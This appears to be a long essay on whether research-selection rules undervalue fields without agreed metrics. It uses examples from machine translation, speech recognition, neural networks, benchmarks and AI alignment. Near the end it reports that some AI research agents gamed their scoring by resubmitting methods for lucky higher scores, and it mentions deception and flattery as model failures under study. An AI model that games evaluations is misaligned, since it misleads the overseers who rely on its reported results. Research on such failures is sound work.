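Opus 5.5's success is compatible with other leading models' low scores on *TASTE* because the tasks are very different. In TasteVal, a model sees the result of each experiment before choosing the next, so it can recover from a bad idea in a few hours. It also receives a score that everyone accepts. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, the conditions in which Wei expects AI to do best.

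TasteVal also gave every participant a fixed problem, so it doesn't test the choice of interesting problems, which its definition of research taste includes. Testing that would require recording people's choices in advance, putting comparable effort into the problems they rejected, and waiting, perhaps for years, to see which problems were solved.

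## Whether these rules undervalue fields that have no agreed metrics

In the expert survey of AI safety research, tests of dangerous abilities came near the top and theory came near the bottom. Perhaps the theory is less promising. Or perhaps rules for choosing problems favour whatever people can already measure. The argument for the second view has three premises:

1. The rules rate a problem lower when nobody can measure progress on it.
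2. Preparadigmatic fields cannot yet measure their progress.
3. These fields succeed more often, or bring larger benefits when they succeed, than their ratings imply.

If all three premises are true, people who follow the rules will consistently spend too little on preparadigmatic fields. The third matters most, because without it the low ratings could be accurate.

### What the rules and grant reviewers penalise

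Most of the five rules explicitly penalise unmeasured work. Wei's and Hassabis's rules both require a clear measure of success, and a team can't set Heilmeier's exams if it can't say how it would recognise success. The effective-altruist formula needs an estimate of tractability, which is hard to make when nobody knows what the whole problem consists of. O'Brien and colleagues built the penalty into their questionnaire by asking whether $10 million would bring measurable advances. Only Hamming's rule is neutral, because people can have a reasonable way to attack a problem before they can measure how well it works.

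Few funders apply any of these rules mechanically, so how reviewers score real proposals also matters. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a competition for medical research grants at a leading university. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 reviewers, which produced 2,130 scores. They measured novelty by counting the pairs of subject terms in each proposal that had never appeared together in earlier publications.

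Highly novel proposals received lower scores. In *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), an earlier version of the study, an increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points. Reviewers' doubts about feasibility explained less than half of this penalty. The effect is modest, but in a contest that funds the top 15%, it would move a proposal from the 88th percentile to just below the cut-off.

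This is indirect evidence for the first premise, because a proposal can be novel without being hard to measure. For example, there may be an obvious test for a new combination of a drug and a disease, but none for a question that philosophers have discussed for centuries. The experiment also recorded only the scores, so it can't show whether the novel proposals deserved better ones.

*Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) tracked the outcomes of more than 130,000 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health funded between 1980 and 2008. A peer-review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, even after the study controlled for the investigator's record and institution. Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* adds that for each ten-point drop in score, a grant was 19% less likely to produce a high-impact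 paper and 14% less likely to produce a patent.

Reviewers therefore know something about which projects will do well, though not much about any single one. Among grants that scored in the best fifth, the score explained only about 1% of the variation in later productivity. A decade later, Si and colleagues' randomised test of AI research ideas also found mostly weak links between the scores of proposals and the scores of the finished projects.

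Li and Agha's data leave out the projects that reviewers rejected, which are the ones the undervaluation argument is about. The funded grants could still be used to test it. If reviewers are too harsh on work without a metric, funded projects of that kind should turn out better than other funded projects with the same score, because their scores would understate their quality. Neither study made that comparison.

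### Translation and speech recognition lose their funding

People who think funders give up too early on fields without agreed metrics often cite machine translation and speech recognition. In 1964, three US agencies that had funded translation research for about a decade set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee. Its chairman was John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who had supervised the development of the transistor. ALPAC (1966) concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was likely soon, which led the government to stop most of its funding.

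The committee counted only translations that needed no human editing, and it had measurements to support its verdict. In a 1965 study, people read different English versions of the same Russian documents and answered questions about them. Readers of unedited machine translations of physics texts were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Comprehension was still 13% lower after a person had corrected the machine's output. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, notes that the committee found no reliable way to measure translation quality, so it set up its own evaluation, which influenced later ones for years.

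The committee also doubted that the government needed the technology. One agency had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. Human translation was cheaper overall for a document with more than 20 readers, because unedited machine output took about twice as long to read. In effective-altruist terms, the committee rated translation low on importance as well as tractability. It wrote that its attitude might have been different if there had been a pressing need.

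Hutchins criticises parts of the report. The committee compared the output of four general systems, two of them still experimental, with twelve sentences from a 1954 demonstration designed to handle only a restricted set of sentences. It also put US spending at $20 million, though American translation research probably received $12–13 million. But he agrees that the translations were poor and that the committee was right to be sceptical.

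The report's judgment of tractability was accurate, since useful general translation did not arrive within twenty years. Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, told the committee he was convinced that fully automatic translation would come some day, but that nobody knew how soon researchers could gain the basic knowledge they needed. He and the report can both be right, because the report's judgment concerned the next few years and his prediction had no date.

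The committee also did not dismiss research that lacked a metric. It thought it wise to "press forward undaunted, in the name of science", and Pierce asked for substantial funding for computational linguistics as a science. The committee opposed funding the science in the hope that it would soon produce a working translator.

Three years later, Pierce attacked speech recognition research in a letter to an acoustics journal. The linguist Mark Liberman quotes the letter at length in *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of the man who led IBM's speech research. Pierce compared the field's appeal to that of schemes for extracting gold from the sea. He complained that researchers built elaborate systems that failed for obscure reasons, so the work was "an experience, not an experiment". He argued that a general speech typewriter was impossible unless it had the intelligence and language knowledge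 of a native speaker.

Pierce was partly wrong about that condition. In 2010 Liberman described speech recognition and translation as quite workable in many applications, though no program then understood language as a native speaker does. But programs did not match people at transcribing ordinary speech until about 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, so Pierce may have been closer to the truth about the full task.

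Liberman thinks the letter did even more damage than the translation report. For most of the next two decades, most American companies and universities either left speech recognition or worked on small problems, such as recognising single words from one speaker. The report's effect on translation was less complete than people often suppose. Hutchins lists projects in Detroit and Texas that continued into the 1970s, and others, at Harvard and elsewhere, that had ended before the committee reported.

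### Shared tests in a field without a theory

Speech research recovered after DARPA began to test it in the mid-1980s. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe how Allen Sears, a programme manager with a small budget, proposed a contest in 1985. DARPA would give every team the same training material and then score their programs on recordings they had not seen. The usual score is the word error rate:

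Word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

A program that gets one word wrong and leaves out another in a ten-word sentence has an error rate of 20%.

Sears's colleague Charles Wayne organised the first contest in 1987, between two programs. One, from Carnegie Mellon University, used rules written by people. The other, from the company BBN, used a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how likely each sound is to follow another. Linguists had called such models "dumb engineering", and years of argument had not settled the dispute. The statistical program won narrowly in 1987 and decisively a year later, when five more teams took part.

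Some researchers complained that the tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But Liberman writes that new groups could join easily because the task and data were ready for them, and that small, steady gains gave DARPA a reason to keep paying for decades before there was a successful product. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, write that no other kind of programme could have got funding in America at the time. That is better evidence for the first premise than the grant studies are, since it concerns measurement rather than novelty.

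The same history is a problem for the second premise. Speech researchers had no shared theory in 1987, and disagreed about whether the subject belonged to linguistics or statistics and whether a program needed rules at all. They could still measure progress by comparing a program's transcript with a person's transcript of the same speech. A field can be preparadigmatic in its theory and still have a metric. Similarly, when CASP began, structural biologists could score a protein's predicted shape without agreeing on how the protein reaches it.

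Researchers had measured the accuracy of speech recognition before Wayne's programme. In his 1969 letter, Pierce accepted that programs could recognise about 95% of words from small vocabularies, but he saw no profitable use for them. DARPA ran a speech programme from 1971 to 1976, which KubeDojo's *Chapter 32* treats as a forerunner of the later tests. A Carnegie Mellon system called Harpy met that programme's targets for vocabulary and accuracy, but funding still stopped. Unlike the earlier programme, Wayne's used shared data and repeated tests, so researchers could see which method was ahead and whether it was improving.

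Some fields have no agreed way to score results. According to the *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems* (1990), researchers who wanted computers to understand written language had few working systems and almost no agreed test sets. Their programs did different jobs in different ways, so groups evaluating their own work often had nothing to compare it with. Other fields where people disagree about what the output should be have the same problem.

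### Neural networks after 1969

In the 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify simple images. The journal *Science* covered it under the headline "Human Brains Replaced?". In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Perceptrons* proved that such networks could not solve some simple problems.

One standard example needs only two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The network should answer "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. A single artificial neuron answers "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t, where w₁ and w₂ are weights that it learns and t is a threshold. The four cases then require:

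- (0, 0) gives "no": t ≥ 0
- (1, 0) gives "yes": w₁ > t
- (0, 1) gives "yes": w₂ > t
- (1, 1) gives "no": w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so the fourth condition cannot hold and no choice of weights works.

A second layer removes the difficulty. One neuron can detect that at least one input is 1, another that both are, and a third can output 1 when only the first of these fires. The proof was correct, but many people took it as a limit on neural networks in general rather than on one design.

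Koch and Peterson describe neural networks as dead until the later 1980s, when David Rumelhart and others popularised a way to train networks with several layers. Neural networks lost ground again in the early 2000s, when the field had plenty of benchmarks. Several other methods were about as accurate and much easier to train, so the scores gave little reason to prefer neural networks.

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a contest in recognising objects in photographs, with an error rate more than ten percentage points below that of any rival. Its design resembled that of a 1989 network, but it had 60 million adjustable parameters instead of about 10,000. It learned from more than a million labelled pictures, on graphics chips developed for video games. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher, says in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that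 there had been a lot of stigma around the approach and that it took striking results on a familiar benchmark to change people's minds.

Neural networks are the best example of an enormous payoff from a neglected idea, but they are weak evidence that these rules undervalue fields without agreed metrics. In the 1970s they were one of many unmeasured approaches to AI, and the rivals that funders supported generously had no better metrics. In the 2000s neural networks did have a metric, but it understated what they could do with more data and computing power. More funding in 1970 might not have produced AlexNet much sooner, because nobody then had the chips or images it needed.

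### The fields that nobody remembers

People chose these successes in hindsight. Someone in 1970 who wanted to back neglected, unmeasured fields would also have found many that went on to produce nothing, and few people write histories of those.

Famous successes can't show whether raters undervalued unmeasured fields unless we also know how many fields failed. Suppose raters gave each of 50 such fields a 5% chance of success. If the ratings were accurate, two or three fields should still succeed, and historians could later present each one as an embarrassing mistake. If there were only 20 fields, accurate ratings would produce three or more successes about 8% of the time, so three successes would be some evidence of undervaluation. Nobody has counted the fields or recorded their ratings, so the famous cases fit both accurate ratings and undervaluation. Forecasting records don't supply the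 missing data, because forecasters mostly ask about tasks with clear tests.

Early AI, the best-documented preparadigmatic field in this history, was overvalued. Its researchers disagreed about what intelligence was and how to study it. Simon and Newell imitated human thinking, McCarthy relied on formal logic, and Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many simple modules. Koch and Peterson report that DARPA gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963, worth more than $20 million today, and then gave two or three million dollars a year to leading researchers at three universities for three decades, with few conditions. Managers who lacked the expertise to assess the work instead watched how nervous a speaker looked and how the other grantees reacted.

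The money did produce some useful results. Expert systems, which applied hand-written rules to a store of facts, worked on narrow tasks such as interpreting laboratory readings. But they proved brittle when companies tried them on broader problems such as medical diagnosis, and funding collapsed in the late 1980s. Koch and Peterson conclude that AI made its most dramatic progress after researchers gave up much of their freedom to set the agenda, and largely for that reason. AI is only one field, and computers also became far more powerful over the same period, so the tests may explain less of the progress than this conclusion suggests. But the case shows that enthusiasm can lead people to overrate a field without metrics as easily as the lack of metrics can lead them to underrate it.

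This makes the third premise the weakest. No reliable evidence supports the version about success rates. The version about larger benefits is more plausible, because one success as valuable as neural networks could make up for many failures. But that version is about importance, so a funder could accept it without changing any estimate of tractability.

A low rating can also be correct until somebody finds a way to measure progress. Pierce's doubts about speech research in 1969 are consistent with DARPA's confidence in 1987, because in between, computers had improved, Jelinek's group at IBM had shown how to compare statistical methods fairly, and DARPA had set up a common test. The rules may undervalue the work of building such a test, which can be tractable when the larger problem is not. ALPAC recognized this in 1966, when it put practical methods for evaluating translations first on its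 list of research to support.

### When a metric misleads

A field can adopt the wrong metric. In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the Winograd schema challenge as a test of common sense. A typical question says, "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", and asks what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The grammar is the same either way, so the inventors expected a program to need some knowledge of objects and containers.

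Guessing on the Winograd Schema Challenge gives 50%, and the best entry in a 2016 contest scored 58%. By 2019 a language model with extra training on similar questions scored about 90%. On WinoGrande, a larger set of such questions filtered to remove telltale word associations, the same kind of model scored 79%, compared with 94% for people. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Davis, Morgenstern and three colleagues accepted that models had beaten the test but did not think this showed that they had common sense. Models have since become far more capable, but the evidence for that comes from much broader tests and from everyday use.

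A rule that rewards clear metrics would have rated the Winograd challenge highly in 2012. That rating would have been correct, since programs solved the challenge within seven years, but it would have misled a funder who wanted machines with common sense. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how scientists came to use benchmarks to justify many claims that their designers did not have in mind. A clear metric also does not guarantee a solution, as researchers in adversarial robustness have had an exact score for years and still have not solved the problem.

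Metrics can also reduce the number of ideas people try. Koch and Peterson counted publications on five AI approaches in 90,000 papers from leading conferences between 1993 and 2018. From 2013, research on deep learning grew very rapidly while work on the other approaches stayed roughly flat, so their share of the field became much smaller. They argue that when work is considered important only if it gets the top score, the safest career choice is to make a small improvement to the current best method. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems with AI evaluation, raises the same concern and adds that current benchmarks suit deep learning because bigger models reliably score higher.

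The publication counts cannot separate this effect from a simpler one: researchers moved to deep learning because it worked better. They also don't show that any of the other approaches would have led to something comparable. But they do show how quickly researchers in a field can stop exploring once they agree on a score, and a funder who uses the same score could not notice what was lost.

### Betting on a problem of unknown difficulty

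It is usually too pessimistic to give a problem no chance of being solved just because progress on it can't be measured. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, which contains the full version of his tractability estimate, explains why. He assumes that solving a problem takes a fixed but unknown amount of resources, and that the problem stays completely unsolved until that amount has been used. If people don't know even roughly how large the amount is, each doubling of the resources used should have about the same chance of solving the problem.

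Suppose that researchers have spent $10 million without success, and that the total cost is equally likely to lie in each tenfold band between $10 million and $10 billion. The chance that raising the total to $20 million solves the problem is:

ln(20/10) / ln(10,000/10) = 0.69 / 6.91 = 10%

The upper line measures how much of the range the new money covers, and the lower line measures how much was left.

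The chance of each doubling rises as failures rule out the cheaper possibilities, but a doubling also costs more each time:

| Spent so far without success | Chance that the next doubling succeeds | Chance that the next $10 million succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10% | 10% |
| $100 million | 15% | 2% |
| $1 billion | 30% | 0.4% |

A $10 million donation is more than twenty times as likely to solve the first problem in this table as the last. This is the best theoretical argument for funding neglected fields, but it applies equally to neglected fields that have a metric. It is therefore no reason to think that unmeasured problems are easier than they are rated.

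The calculation also assumes that a solution exists. In reply to a reader, Cotton-Barratt suggested multiplying the result by the probability that the problem is solvable. If that probability starts at 50%, the chance of success in the first doubling is 5%. Each failure should slightly lower the probability that a solution exists. After $1 billion without success, two-thirds of the range is gone and that probability has fallen to 25%, so the next doubling would have about a 7.5% chance of success, compared with 30% if a solution were certain to exist.

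People are rarely as ignorant as the model assumes. ALPAC's members had seen the output of four translation systems and could tell that doubling the budget would not fix it. Cotton-Barratt accepts that such knowledge should change the estimate near the start of the range. The assumption of a single threshold is also wrong for some problems. Liberman describes progress in speech recognition and translation as a very large number of small improvements, with no major breakthrough. In such fields, half the necessary spending produces something partly useful rather than nothing, so the model understates the return.

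The chance of success is only part of an investment's value. In a follow-up post, Cotton-Barratt compares what would happen with and without the extra investment. By that standard, funding neural networks in 1970 would have been valuable only to the extent that it made the later results arrive sooner.

### Measured and unmeasured problems in AI alignment

AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend, includes problems of both kinds. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten measurable problems, such as deception, flattery of users and obedience to disguised harmful requests. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had to find ways of training small open models to behave better. They scored each method on three to five benchmarks by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

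Share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 60% to 70% has closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks by taking the geometric mean of these shares, so a method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

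The agents reduced all ten failures. On each, the top-ranked method also did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each in model fees, so a full run cost just under $1,000, not counting the computing for training. The best methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on the seven failures the researchers had made proposals for. That comparison favours the agents, because each researcher submitted an idea without being able to test and improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

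The agents' success supports Wei's rule, since their problems had quick, agreed checks. But the results also depended on how good those checks were. When agents improved their score on only one benchmark, the result did not carry over to others. Of 1,601 attempts, 39 involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer. Agents also have no benchmark to improve on for failures that nobody has seen yet.

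If agents can work on measured problems this cheaply, human researchers may now do more good by developing ways to measure the problems that lack them. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks and agents search for methods. They also propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test for it. Rules that reward existing metrics would undervalue that kind of work.

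Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, is further from having such tests. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, describes a network's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hoped each item would match one of the network's basic concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) found that larger dictionaries contained concepts that smaller ones had missed, and that items could often be split further. An item for Einstein, for example, split into items for scientists, Germany and famous people. The splitting had no obvious stopping point, and researchers were still arguing about the right basic unit in late 2026.

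They also disagree about what counts as success. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues tested more than 200 of these dictionaries for *SAEBench* (2025) and found that those with better scores on the usual technical measures were not reliably more useful in practice. The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simpler methods detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and it gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. The team had tested them on a practical task with a known answer, as DARPA did for speech. But detecting harmful requests is only one use of interpretability, and a method could do it well without explaining how a network works.

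Cotton-Barratt's model would give a reasonable chance of solving interpretability with each doubling of spending, if the cost of solving it is as uncertain as it looks. But the model assumes that people would recognise a solution once spending reached the amount needed. Two interpretability researchers who disagree about the basic units might also disagree about whether a finished account of a network explains it.
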